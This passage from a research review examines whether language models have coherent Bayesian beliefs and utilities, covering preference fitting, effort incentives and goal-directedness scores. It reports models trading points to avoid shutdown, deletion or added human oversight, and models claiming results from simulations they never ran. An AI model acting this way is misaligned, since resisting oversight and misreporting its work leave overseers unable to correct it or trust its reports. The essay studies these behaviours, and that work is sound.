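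Kim and colleagues point out that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but does not prove it. Even a model that passed every test could be explained in several ways. Suppose a model picks option A with probability 0.6 and option B with probability 0.4, then repeats its first answer forever. After that first answer, its forecast for A becomes either 1 or 0, but the average across runs is still 0.6. This model passes both the martingale test and the reordering test because it behaves like a Bayesian who is certain that all the answers will be the same, though it may only be copying its first answer.

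### Whether "approximately Bayesian" is a rescue

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models break exchangeability but argue that it is more useful to ask how much this worsens their forecasts, which they measure by log loss. A forecast that gave probability q to what happened has a log loss of −log₂ q bits, so a forecast of 0.5 has a loss of one bit and a forecast of 0.25 has a loss of two. If the data follow the Bayesian's probabilities, any other forecaster has a higher average loss, and the excess measures how far its forecasts are from the Bayesian ones.

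They prove that the average excess for a single ordering of the examples is the sum of the excess that would remain after averaging the model's forecasts over all orderings and the extra excess from using only one. Suppose the exact forecast is 0.667, and a model gives 0.600 with the examples in one order and 0.733 with them in the other. The average of its forecasts is exactly right, which is the sense in which a model can be Bayesian "in expectation". Using one order at random still adds an average of about 0.015 bits of excess per toss.

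After 256 tosses, two Qwen2.5 models, with about 7 and 14 billion weights, had excesses of 0.020 and 0.011 bits, respectively. A forecaster who gives 0.58 when the exact forecast is 0.50 has an excess of about 0.020 bits. That error of 0.08 is large compared with a Bayesian's uncertainty about a fair coin's bias after 256 tosses, which is about 0.03. A rule that counted heads in only the last 30 or so tosses would also have an excess of about 0.020 bits.

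Chlon and colleagues compared the models with non-Bayesian alternatives, as the critics of Bayesian psychology had asked. One alternative forecasts the proportion of heads so far. The models' forecasts were closer to the Bayesian ones than to this rule's, by the widest margin when there were few examples. But the rule is easy to beat early on because it assigns zero probability to any result that has not yet occurred. With many examples the margin disappears, since any sensible rule ends up near the true frequency. Another alternative adds one to each count first, which for a coin gives exactly the forecasts of a Bayesian with a uniform prior. A rule that ignores old tosses, or gives recent ones more weight, would be a harder test because it would also explain why order matters.

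The reply is therefore either a measured tolerance or a post hoc rescue, depending on the claim it is used to support. It is a tolerance if the claim is about the quality of forecasts, because it has a unit, other researchers can check it, and a bad enough model would fail. It is a rescue if someone uses it to keep the original claim that the model infers a hidden task by Bayes' rule. That claim implied that order would not matter, but it did. Chlon and colleagues then changed the measure, and many non-Bayesian forecasters would do well on the new one. To revive the original claim, its defenders would have to choose a maximum excess in advance, name a rival that should exceed it, and test the model and the rival on new data with few examples.

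The Bayesian model can still be useful as a benchmark, which is the only use methodological Bayesians claim for it. Ku and colleagues argue that even a rough match helps, because a system's departures from the ideal solution show what an account of its internal workings has to explain.

### Beliefs that models put into words

Models also state probabilities and argue for them, and these stated beliefs need separate tests. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, studied how beliefs change as a model reasons. The questions concerned future events, opinions from an online debating forum, and whether a conference would accept a paper. A second model read the reasoning and rated the belief it expressed at the start and at the end, from 0 to 1. The score is the slope M in

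belief after − belief before = c + M × belief before + error

where c is a constant. If M is 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.8 moves up by 0.06 more, on average, than one that starts at 0.2. He and colleagues found such entrenchment across models, subjects and styles of prompt. Where the true answers later became available, higher scores went with less accurate forecasts.

A positive score is a warning sign, but a perfect Bayesian can also get one, because the martingale property concerns what an agent expects by its own probabilities, while the score depends on what actually happens. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.6 to each of 100 events, of which 80 happen, and 0.4 to each of another 100, of which 20 happen. When it learns the outcomes, its average belief moves from 0.6 to 0.8 in the first group and from 0.4 to 0.2 in the second. Its prior was too cautious, so M is 2 even though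 the agent followed Bayes' rule throughout. Falck and colleagues avoided this problem by letting each model generate its own future data. The objection is also weaker when a model changes its mind through its own reasoning, with no new evidence from outside. The main worry then is that the judge may mistake a more emphatic style for a stronger belief, though He and colleagues got consistent results with several judges.

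Another approach is to give the model the prior and the likelihoods and check whether it finds the posterior. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tests this in five invented worlds, each with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt stated how common each class was and how each experiment behaved, so there was one exact answer and no one could choose a prior to suit the results. Models had to update after every result and pick the next experiment. Without reasoning, they ended up giving the true class over 30 percentage points less probability than an exact Bayesian did. With reasoning, recent open models came close to the exact posterior, and Gemma-4-31B identified proteins as well as the exact Bayesian did.

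In a harder version, no formula gives the likelihoods, so the model has to estimate them by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly when it could only reason. Models limited to reasoning identified the need for a simulation, then reported results from one they had never run. When Filbry and colleagues let Gemini write and run Python code, it built a working simulation and came close to the right posterior.

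This is good evidence that, given explicit probabilities and enough computation, these models update as if they were Bayesians. It is much weaker evidence of how they revise opinions when nobody has set out the problem. They may then neglect Bayes' rule, as a student who can apply it in an exam may when reading the news.

Filbry and colleagues' other results support this caution. They asked models for probabilities of related future events and looked for a Dutch book, a set of bets at the stated odds that loses money whatever happens. When they asked about each event in a separate chat, they found Dutch books in more than half of 30 scenarios for almost every model and type of inconsistency. When they asked about all the events in one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to a single scenario for Gemma. The models could make their answers agree when the earlier ones were in the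 same chat, but their answers in separate chats did not come from a single set of probabilities.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash 2026) found more consistency across separate chats. In one task, the prompt gives the track record of a news source that has made a claim. A model might give a probability of 0.7 that the source is careful, 0.9 that a careful source's claim would be true, and 0.5 that a careless source's claim would be true. It should then give the claim a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate chat. On average, the direct answers differed from the calculated ones by only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

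The two studies are compatible. Potash put the same records into every prompt, whereas Filbry and colleagues' models had to rely on background knowledge, which they may apply differently in a new chat. Potash also measured the size of the errors, while even a small error can allow a Dutch book. The studies also tested different models.

Potash's method also gives "approximately coherent" a definite meaning. Asking the same questions in three wordings separates random variation from inconsistency that persists across all three. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average error, but most of GLM's came from variation between wordings, which averaging would reduce, while Gemini's inconsistency persisted. In all seven models, less coherent answers also tended to be further from the truth.

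### Why Bayesian prediction leaves goals open

A model that passed all of these tests would have well-behaved probabilities but not necessarily utilities, since Bayes' rule contains none. If the model gives heads a probability of 0.667, an agent that wants to win will use this forecast to bet on heads, and one that wants to lose will use it to bet on tails. Some safety researchers hope to make use of this separation between prediction and goals. Potash describes Scientist AI, a proposal from the organisation LawZero to train a predictor towards the Bayesian posterior without making it an agent that pursues goals.

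Predicting what people with goals will do isn't evidence that a model has goals of its own. Given the first half of a swindler's letter, a good predictor will expect more swindling in the second half. That forecast reflects what the swindler wants, and a predictor with any goal, or none, could make it. Evidence of the model's own goals has to come from what it does when it can affect the outcome.

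Knowing a model's probabilities would make that evidence easier to interpret. For example, an independent measurement of P(rain) would have distinguished the two umbrella walkers in the previous section. This works only if the model's choices depend on the measured probabilities, which coherence does not guarantee. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) treats this dependence as a separate question from coherence, since a decision maker can act faithfully on beliefs that break the laws of probability.

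## Whether stated beliefs and preferences predict what models do

Researchers can ask a model what it believes and prefers, and would like to use the answers to predict its decisions. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report when asked, from revealed preferences, which their choices show, because the two often differ. The gap could be wide for a language model, since an answer in one chat and a decision in another come from separate runs of the network.

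### Fitting utilities to pairwise choices

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked whether language models merely repeat opinions or have values that shape their decisions. They asked models to state a preference between two outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and then looked for a utility function that fitted the answers.

Their method follows a model of choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. It supposes that the utility of each outcome i varies at random around a mean μ_i with variance σ_i², and that the chooser picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of choosing i over j is then

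P(i over j) = Φ((μ_i − μ_j) / √(σ_i² + σ_j²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is 0.50 at 0, 0.84 at 1 and 0.98 at 2. A program finds the means and variances that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose all variances are equal, and a model chooses A over B 84% of the time and B over C 84% of the time. The utility gap between A and C must then be twice the gap between A and B, so the model should choose A over C 98% of the time. If it chooses A only 60% of the time, the utilities don't fit its choices.

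Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models "form increasingly coherent value structures" as they become more capable, and that adjusting outward behaviour may not be enough to steer them. Developers had not intended some of the fitted preferences, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others.

A good fit rules out some patterns of choice, because the researchers list the outcomes in advance and each outcome keeps the same utility in every comparison. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven models. The outcomes were human lives saved (grouped by religion or by nationality), animals saved (grouped by species), and political policies. The 136 policies, for example, form 9,180 pairs. Zhou and Ackerman set aside 459 of these, fitted utilities to each model's choices on the rest, and used them to predict its choices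 on the pairs they had set aside. Across all models and kinds of outcome, the predictions were right 94.4% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The simple rule "save more lives" would predict many of the same answers, because three of the four kinds of outcome state how many lives would be saved, and within any one group the fitted utilities rose almost perfectly with that number. The fourth kind, policies, includes no such numbers, but the utilities still predicted 92.1% of the choices about policies.

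The fit therefore supports an as-if claim about choices between the listed outcomes in one question format. It does not answer the question Mazeika and colleagues began with, because a network that predicted the answers of one imaginary person with steady opinions would produce an equally consistent ranking, even if the ranking affected nothing else the network did.

### Wording, option order and forced choice

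In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object that most of the outcomes in *Utility Engineering* are abstract or unrealistic, and that the models face no consequences for their answers. Other objections concern the format of the question.

A forced choice hides the absence of a preference. Someone who cannot compare a holiday in Rome with one in Oslo must still name one, and the answer looks the same as that of someone who is indifferent or has a weak preference. Zhou and Ackerman counted every unusable reply as half a vote for each option, which treats a failure to compare two outcomes as indifference between them. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B to answer A or B and found that about a quarter of the model's probability went to other tokens, which a forced choice can discard.

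Buchanan and Foster also tested the effect of option order. Twelve models chose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation. When the two portfolios were identical, an unbiased chooser would pick each label half the time. GPT-4o chose its favoured label more than 99% of the time on average. Llama 3.1 8B, the least biased of the original models, did so about 58% of the time.

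Researchers can correct for this by asking each question twice with the options swapped. Suppose a model's true log-odds favour portfolio X by 1, and the label A adds 3 to whichever option carries it. The log-odds for A are 4 when X is labelled A and 2 when the other portfolio is. Half the difference is 1, the true value. Averaging the model's choices works less well. The model picks X 98% of the time in the first order and 12% in the second, an average of 55%, whereas a true log-odds of 1 implies 73%. Averaging choices across both orders therefore preserves the direction of a preference but can make a clear preference look like near indifference.

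Swapping the options does not remove every effect of the menu. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both others in return and risk. Under the softmax rule with fixed utilities, adding it should not change the odds between the original two. On their index, where 1 means no change, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.92, GPT-4o 0.30 and Gemma 4 0.12. A score of 0.12 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15. A model with a strong preference would usually still choose the same portfolio, but a nearly indifferent one could switch.

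Changes of wording are harder to interpret, because some give a reason to choose differently. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that describing a purchase as a special treat, instead of a normal one, raised models' rate of choosing a premium option by 248%. A shopper with stable preferences might well spend more on a treat. Paying with a gift card instead of a checking account raised the rate by 36%, which is harder to justify because the money buys the same things. A utility function over products alone fits neither result. To test a utility function fairly, researchers have to say beforehand which changes of context should matter.

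### Offering a preferred outcome as a reward

Zhou and Ackerman's main experiment tested whether a model does better work for outcomes with higher fitted utility. The seven models wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese passages into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model wrote one entry for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models compared the entries in both orders, without seeing the promised outcomes, and chose the winner by majority vote.

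If the utilities acted as incentives, the entry written for the preferred outcome should usually win. It won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. These rates exclude ties, which made up more than half of the 8,400 comparisons. Larger gaps in utility did not make the preferred outcome's entry more likely to win. Even entries written with the prospect of saving 1,000 people were no better than those written for a competition with no stated outcome.

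The same tasks and judges did detect other influences:

| Comparison | Win rate for the first-named version |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Plain exhortation to try hard against no exhortation | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The exhortation helped reliably in 25 of the 28 combinations. Essays written with it were about 17 words longer, used rarer words and had more developed arguments. The promised outcomes produced no such differences that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

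A defender of the utilities could reply that the model did not believe the offer, or that it was already doing its best. Both replies fit into the expected-utility formula. Extra effort is worthwhile when

b × Δ × u > c

where b is the probability that the sponsor will pay, Δ is the amount by which extra effort raises the chance of winning, u is how much better the outcome is than nothing, and c is the cost of the effort. Suppose c is 0.1, Δ is 0.2, and u is 2 for the preferred outcome and 0.2 for the dispreferred one. If b is 1, only the preferred outcome justifies the effort, by 0.4 to 0.1. If b falls to 0.1, or Δ to 0.02, neither outcome does.

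The results for harmful outcomes count somewhat against the explanation that the model doesn't believe the sponsor will pay, since the sponsor's promise clearly affected the work. But safety training may make a model write worse whenever a prompt mentions something harmful, whether or not it expects anyone to pay. A better experiment would measure b by asking the model in a separate chat how likely the sponsor is to pay. Researchers could make real donations and vary the evidence, including records of past payments in some prompts and signs of fraud in others. The advantage of the preferred outcome should grow with b. If the advantage were still absent when the model put b at 95%, disbelief could not explain the result. Researchers could also run the experiment on a model trained to work harder for a known outcome, to check that the design can detect such a preference.

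Zhou and Ackerman tested the second reply by comparing entries written for preferred outcomes with entries from the ordinary prompt, which had lost to entries written under exhortation. The entries for preferred outcomes won 48.6% of the time, so the models could have done better but didn't. A subtler defence is that if effort has no downside for a model, it should do its best for any welcome outcome, so working equally hard to save one person or 1,000 would be rational. But if the models had already been doing their best, exhortation could not have improved their entries.

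An exhortation may affect which style a model uses as well as how hard it tries. To separate the two, researchers could use a task in which the only way to do better is to do more of the same work, such as checking a long file for errors, and let the model stop at any point. Some of the promised outcomes should be ones that the model rates as worse than nothing, so that even a model already working as hard as it can would have a reason to do less.

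*Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in an agentic task leading to a donation depended on the donation's recipient. This conflicts with a general claim that preferences never affect effort, but it could be consistent with Zhou and Ackerman's results if the models gave up mainly when training had taught them not to help the recipient.

Preferences also predict some decisions that do not involve effort. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues, in *When do LLM preferences predict downstream behavior?* (2026), found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and patterns of refusal, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Advising someone where to donate is close to the original question, since the model again compares outcomes and names one. But a model will write a better essay to bring about a preferred outcome only if its ranking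 of outcomes also influences its writing, an otherwise unrelated process.

Zhou and Ackerman infer that undesirable preferences found in pairwise choices are not necessarily a safety concern. The donation results limit this inference, because a model that ranks people by nationality could give biased advice without working harder for the people it ranks highest. Zhou and Ackerman also did not test the most capable models of the time.

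### Choices that a model has to carry out

Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose tasks and then perform them. In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 80 or 160 temperatures, or writing 16 or 32 metaphors. They picked the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones of similar length. This difference was larger in more capable models, most clearly among those that always reason before answering.

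In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Nearly all preferred questions that led to the kind of text they wrote when free to write anything, which was usually contemplative. They avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Among professional tasks, scientific and technical work was near the top of their preferences and real estate was at the bottom.

Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives do not easily explain many of these preferences, but some simpler explanations still need testing. Unlike writing metaphors, converting temperatures has right and wrong answers. A model that makes an error in 1% of conversions will get all 80 right 45% of the time but all 160 right only 20% of the time, so training for correctness could lead it to choose the shorter list. Tests using tedious tasks with almost no room for error, such as copying one word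 many times, would distinguish this explanation from an aversion to tedium. A network trained to predict text might also favour questions whose answers it assigns high probability, and the researchers built the "leisure" questions from the models' own writing.

Wang and colleagues compare their design to economic experiments in which people receive what they choose and so have a reason to choose carefully. Experimenters can rely on money mattering to people, but nobody has shown independently that it matters to a model which task it has to do, and this is the question under study. Still, the design tests real choices of task, which are closer to what a deployed agent does than rankings of kayaks and poverty rates are.

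Wang and colleagues measured coherence by the probability that a model's choices among three options form a cycle. More capable models had fewer cycles among questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycling. When they excluded models with a strong bias towards one position, the correlation weakened to −0.60 for questions and to −0.25 for professional tasks, and the latter could easily be due to chance. They prefer the results with all models included, since a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable for testing whether a model can be led into cyclic choices, but much less so for testing whether more capable models have more definite values.

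### Points against shutdown

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested whether models would give up points to avoid a penalty or gain a reward. The prompt told a model to maximise its points by picking 1, 2 or 3, and it received that many points. In five versions, picking 3 also brought a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or more human oversight, with a severity from 0 to 10. In a sixth, picking 2 earned free time. The researchers asked each of eight models 50 times at each level of severity.

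Of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, the researchers counted five (10.4%) as meaningfully coherent, because the model's choices changed substantially and in an orderly way as the consequence became more severe. Another 17 showed weak trade-offs, many of them erratic, and 26 showed none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the threat of deletion up to a severity of 4 and avoided it from 5 upwards. Claude Opus 4.1 avoided deletion at any severity above 0, but never changed its choice when the penalty was shutdown.

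A model can be coherent without showing a trade-off. Suppose each point adds 1 to its utility and each level of severity subtracts k. The model should pick 3 points over 2 until k times the severity exceeds 1. If k is 0.22, it switches between severities 4 and 5. If k is 0.05, it picks 3 at every severity, just as a model that cared only about points would. The last two models would both count as showing no trade-off, though each maximises a fixed utility function. Erratic choices are better evidence against a utility function, especially when a model picks 3 less often at a moderate severity than at a high one.

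Mikaelson and colleagues also considered whether models avoid shutdown only to keep scoring points. If so, models told that the round was the last should have stopped avoiding shutdown. Their behaviour did not consistently change in this way, so the aim of collecting points alone does not explain the results.

### Attitudes to risk

Having tested consistency, Buchanan and Foster estimated how much each model dislikes risk. They assumed that a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ has the expected utility

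V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

Here β is a measure of risk aversion, not the softmax parameter of earlier sections. All twelve models had a positive β, from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. These two values imply different choices between a portfolio with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation and one with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation. The formula gives the portfolios utilities of 6.9 and 4.6 for Qwen, which should choose the riskier one, and −1.4 and 3.6 for Ministral, which should choose the safer one.

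Buchanan and Foster point out that the softmax rule for choosing a token has the same form as an economist's random utility model, but the evidence of preferences comes from tests that the models could have failed. Every model preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and all but Claude 4.5 Haiku, which scored 86%, had consistent rankings in at least 95% of the sets of three tested. The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B towards a risk parameter, β, of 0.0045, then estimated it at 0.00456 from menus not used in training. The method can therefore recover a known attitude to risk, at least for one-token choices between portfolios.

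*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) studied risk in a setting where the model's own beliefs mattered. Each model received nine offers of programming work in a row, and stated its probability of success before accepting or declining each one. Success earned $1 and failure cost $1. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could do half of them.

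All the models were overconfident, even after repeated failures, but some, including Claude Sonnet 3.5, learned to decline more offers and made more money. Barkan and colleagues concluded that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their stated probabilities. Each model mostly accepted offers when its confidence was above some threshold and declined them when it was below, and the thresholds implied a utility function that rose with wealth.

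The second part of this evidence is empty. At wealth w, a model with threshold p should be indifferent when its confidence is exactly p, so

p × [u(w + 1) − u(w)] = (1 − p) × [u(w) − u(w − 1)]

If the threshold p is 0.7, the next dollar gained is worth 0.43 times as much as the last one, and if p is 0.2, it is worth four times as much. Any threshold between 0 and 1 gives a positive ratio, so the fitted utility always rises with wealth and the test could not have failed.

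The first part makes a testable claim, but a weaker one than it seems. Barkan and colleagues fitted a separate threshold for each level of wealth, then tested the thresholds on the same decisions they had used to fit them. A model that accepts every offer also fits a threshold of zero perfectly, whatever probabilities it states. And because each model gave its probability and then its decision in one reply, it may have chosen the decision to match the probability. It would be a much better test to ask for the two in separate chats, and to fit the thresholds on half of the offers before predicting decisions on the rest.

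### Why the verdicts on coherence differ

These studies use "coherent" for at least four properties. *Utility Engineering* and *AI Revealed Preferences* test whether a model's choices fit a single ranking. Buchanan and Foster also test whether the strength of a preference stays the same when the available options change. *Beyond Mimicry* requires a model to give up points as a threat grows, and Zhou and Ackerman test whether a ranking affects work on another task.

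A simple program could produce most of these results. It would store a score for each outcome, add a large bonus to whichever option came first, and write essays with a separate routine that did not use the scores. Its choices would fit a single ranking once researchers corrected for order. It would almost always choose the first of two identical portfolios, and offering it a preferred outcome would not improve its essays. The published results do not show that language models work like this, but the example shows why 94.4% accuracy and a 51.2% win rate in the same study do not contradict each other.

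Any judgment about whether a utility function describes a model has to specify the situations it covers. A fitted utility function predicts new choices between listed outcomes or simple portfolios well, but most of the evidence suggests that it doesn't predict how much effort a model puts into a task.

### Testing stated beliefs without knowing the utilities

In the contract study, the researchers had to estimate the utilities to judge the beliefs. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, by Yamin and colleagues, avoids this with two tests that hold for a very wide class of utility functions. In one chat, a model reads a patient's details x and states the probability p that the patient has a disease. In a separate chat, it reads the same details and decides whether to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. The researchers know whether each patient really has the disease.

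The first test is that, once we know the model's stated probability p, its action should give no further information about the disease. Suppose a model states a probability of 0.3 for 200 patients, diagnoses the disease in 100 of them and rules it out in the other 100. If 40 people in each group are ill, the model passes even though its stated probability was too low, because the test doesn't measure accuracy. If 60 of the first group and 20 of the second are ill, the model fails, because its decisions used information about the disease that its stated probability left out.

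This follows from the expected-utility formula. With θ = 1 for disease and θ = 0 for no disease, the expected utility of action a is

v_a(p) = p × u(a, 1) + (1 − p) × u(a, 0)

The patient's details affect each action's expected utility only through p, so an action has the same expected utility for any two patients with the same p, whatever the function u is. The agent may still choose at random between actions, but that random choice is unrelated to who is ill.

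The second test is that choices should shift in order as p rises. Let q_a(p) be the probability of choosing action a, and let d_a = u(a, 1) − u(a, 0), the extra value of that action when the patient is ill. For any higher probability p′, the test requires

Σ q_a(p′) d_a ≥ Σ q_a(p) d_a

With only two actions, a model that diagnoses 10% of patients at p = 0.2 and 60% at p = 0.5 should not diagnose only 30% at p = 0.8. With three actions, the share of one action may rise and then fall as p increases. For example, deferral can be most common at intermediate values of p.

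The proof allows for imperfect choosers. Suppose the agent picks its choice probabilities to maximise Σ q_a v_a(p) − C(q), where C is a penalty that keeps it from always taking the best action. The softmax rule is one case. At p, the agent's actual choice probabilities must do at least as well as those it would use at p′, and the reverse holds at p′. Adding the two inequalities cancels the penalties and leaves

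Σ [q_a(p′) − q_a(p)] × [v_a(p′) − v_a(p)] ≥ 0

The second bracket equals (p′ − p) × d_a, and dividing by p′ − p gives the test. Since nobody knows the model's utilities, the researchers search for any values of d_a that satisfy the test and count a failure only if none exist.

Both tests require utility to depend only on the action and the state. If it could also depend on the patient's details, Shah's construction would fit any set of decisions, even those of a model with no beliefs about disease. But with this restriction, a model can fail the first test even if it reports its beliefs faithfully. For example, it might defer more often for newborns because a mistake would be worse for them, even when it states the same probability. If its stated probabilities were also less accurate for newborns, its actions would carry information about the disease and it would fail. Yamin and colleagues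 accept this and count anything in the decisions that predicts the disease as part of the belief.

They ran the tests on four tasks (heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children) with GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test. To measure how much the failures mattered, the researchers predicted each patient's condition from the stated probability alone and from the probability and the action together. Adding the action reduced the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 5% for both DeepSeek and GPT-5 with high reasoning. It made no difference for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes, so a failure can be statistically clear but too small to matter in practice.

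The models did better on the second test. Choices clearly shifted in order in nine of the 16 combinations, and six more were compatible with a weaker version that allows no shift. Only the combination of Llama and fever clearly failed. So for the strongest models, the stated probability is a useful but incomplete guide to the decision. The probability and the decision came from separate chats, so this is better evidence of a connection than the agreement within a single reply that Barkan and colleagues found.

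Yamin and colleagues also checked whether each model's probabilities were consistent with one another, much as Potash did. Models were typically much less consistent than a statistical baseline, and those that did well on the tests of action did not necessarily do well on this test. A model's decision can closely follow a stated probability that is inconsistent with its other probabilities.

A model that passes both tests behaves like some near-rational agent who holds the stated beliefs, but it may not hold them itself. The two umbrella walkers make the same choices with different probabilities and utilities, so either could state the other's probabilities and still pass. The tests also don't measure whether the model's aims are good. A model that consistently diagnosed healthy patients as sick and sent sick ones home would pass both, as long as its decisions followed its stated probabilities.

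## Inferring goals from behaviour and predicting new situations

Even when a model's decisions closely follow its stated beliefs, we may not know what it is trying to achieve. People often predict what a system will do in a new situation by attributing a goal to it and working out what would serve that goal. The prediction depends on the assumption that the goal will still fit the system's behaviour in that situation.

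### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), Dennett held that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. This is an as-if claim because it doesn't require the system to have any particular internal mechanism.

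*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. If bears act on this belief, they should sleep less in a mild winter, but if short days trigger hibernation, a mild winter should make no difference. Both explanations fit every cold winter on record, so we would need to observe bears in a mild winter to tell them apart.

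A thermostat behaves as if it wanted the room to be at a certain temperature, but that goal predicts its behaviour well only while the wiring stays the same. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, points out that if someone connects the thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater, a drop in temperature will make it call for more cooling, and the room will get colder still. Levine nevertheless considers the intentional stance an increasingly useful way to describe and predict AI agents.

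### A score for how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a number. A decision is goal-directed towards a utility function U to the extent that "it is optimising U" predicts the decision better than chance does. The calculation uses the softmax rule and gives β whatever value fits best:

G(U) = max over β of the average of [log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n)]

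Here s is the situation, a is the action the system took, n is the number of available actions, and π_β(a | s) is the probability of that action under the softmax rule. The average is over the system's actual behaviour. If the system makes several decisions in a row, the sum includes the terms for all of them. MacDermott and colleagues use the softmax rule because it is the most random policy that achieves a given expected utility, so using it requires no assumptions about the system beyond its utility function and level of skill.

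Their example is a mouse in the middle of a very small maze. The mouse notices cheese on the left or on the right, with equal probability, and moves towards it 80% of the time. Suppose getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. Under the softmax rule the mouse heads for the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), which equals 0.8 when β is about 0.69. The average log probability of its moves is then

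0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

A coin toss would give ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

The score measures how strongly the behaviour supports the fitted goal over random movement. Ten runs with eight moves towards the cheese are about 7 times as probable under that goal as under random movement, since exp(10 × 0.19) is about 7. Ten runs that all go towards the cheese are 1,024 times as probable. Because β may be negative, a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues note that adding a minus sign to the scores of systems that do worse than chance would distinguish avoiding the cheese from seeking it.

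Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of aiming for it. MacDermott and colleagues computed the best policies for a small grid with a cliff, occasional wind and a goal area of varying size. The score for reaching the goal area fell as the area grew, because more policies reach a large area without aiming for it. The highest score across many utility functions stayed high, however, because the policies headed for the nearest squares in the area and so fitted a narrower goal very well.

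Such a search needs a list of variables that the utility may depend on. If the list includes the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because one can construct a utility function to fit any behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be uninformative.

Their mathematics also shows that a means can look like an end. If a system can influence a distant outcome only through a nearer one, its best score for the nearer outcome is at least as high as for the distant one. For example, a mouse that collects cheese only to feed its young will look at least as goal-directed towards cheese as towards feeding them. If somebody else starts to feed the young, the mouse may lose interest in cheese, and its score for cheese would not have predicted this.

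The score's main weakness is that it uses random movement as its baseline, which is easy to beat. A mouse that always turns right scores 0.69 for a utility function that favours being at the right-hand end, but the rule "turn right" predicts its moves equally well.

### Separating willingness from ability

A low score can mean that a system is not pursuing the goal, or that it is pursuing it badly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what its abilities would allow:

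GD = (R − R₀) / (R_max − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of random actions, and R_max is the best average result that a system with the model's abilities could get. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, even if they are poor.

Everitt and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in March and April 2025, in a simulated world of blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10% of the block's height. To find R_max, the researchers first had the model separately estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated how well it would choose its two blocks if its height estimates had errors of the same size.

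Two blocks chosen at random from the five have an average total height of 15 centimetres, and the two tallest have an average of 17.5. In an invented example, one model measures well enough to average 17, but its towers average 16.4. It gains 1.4 centimetres over random choice out of a possible 2, so it scores 0.7. A second model measures less accurately and could average only 16.4, but it scores 1 because its towers reach that height.

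Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. On a task that also required carrying out a building plan despite distractions, both scored very high, though neither did the task perfectly. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at carrying out plans as a separate task but no better than the others when this was part of the larger one, so its score was lower.

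Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers slightly, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its abilities allowed. Encouragement had also improved models' essays in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment.

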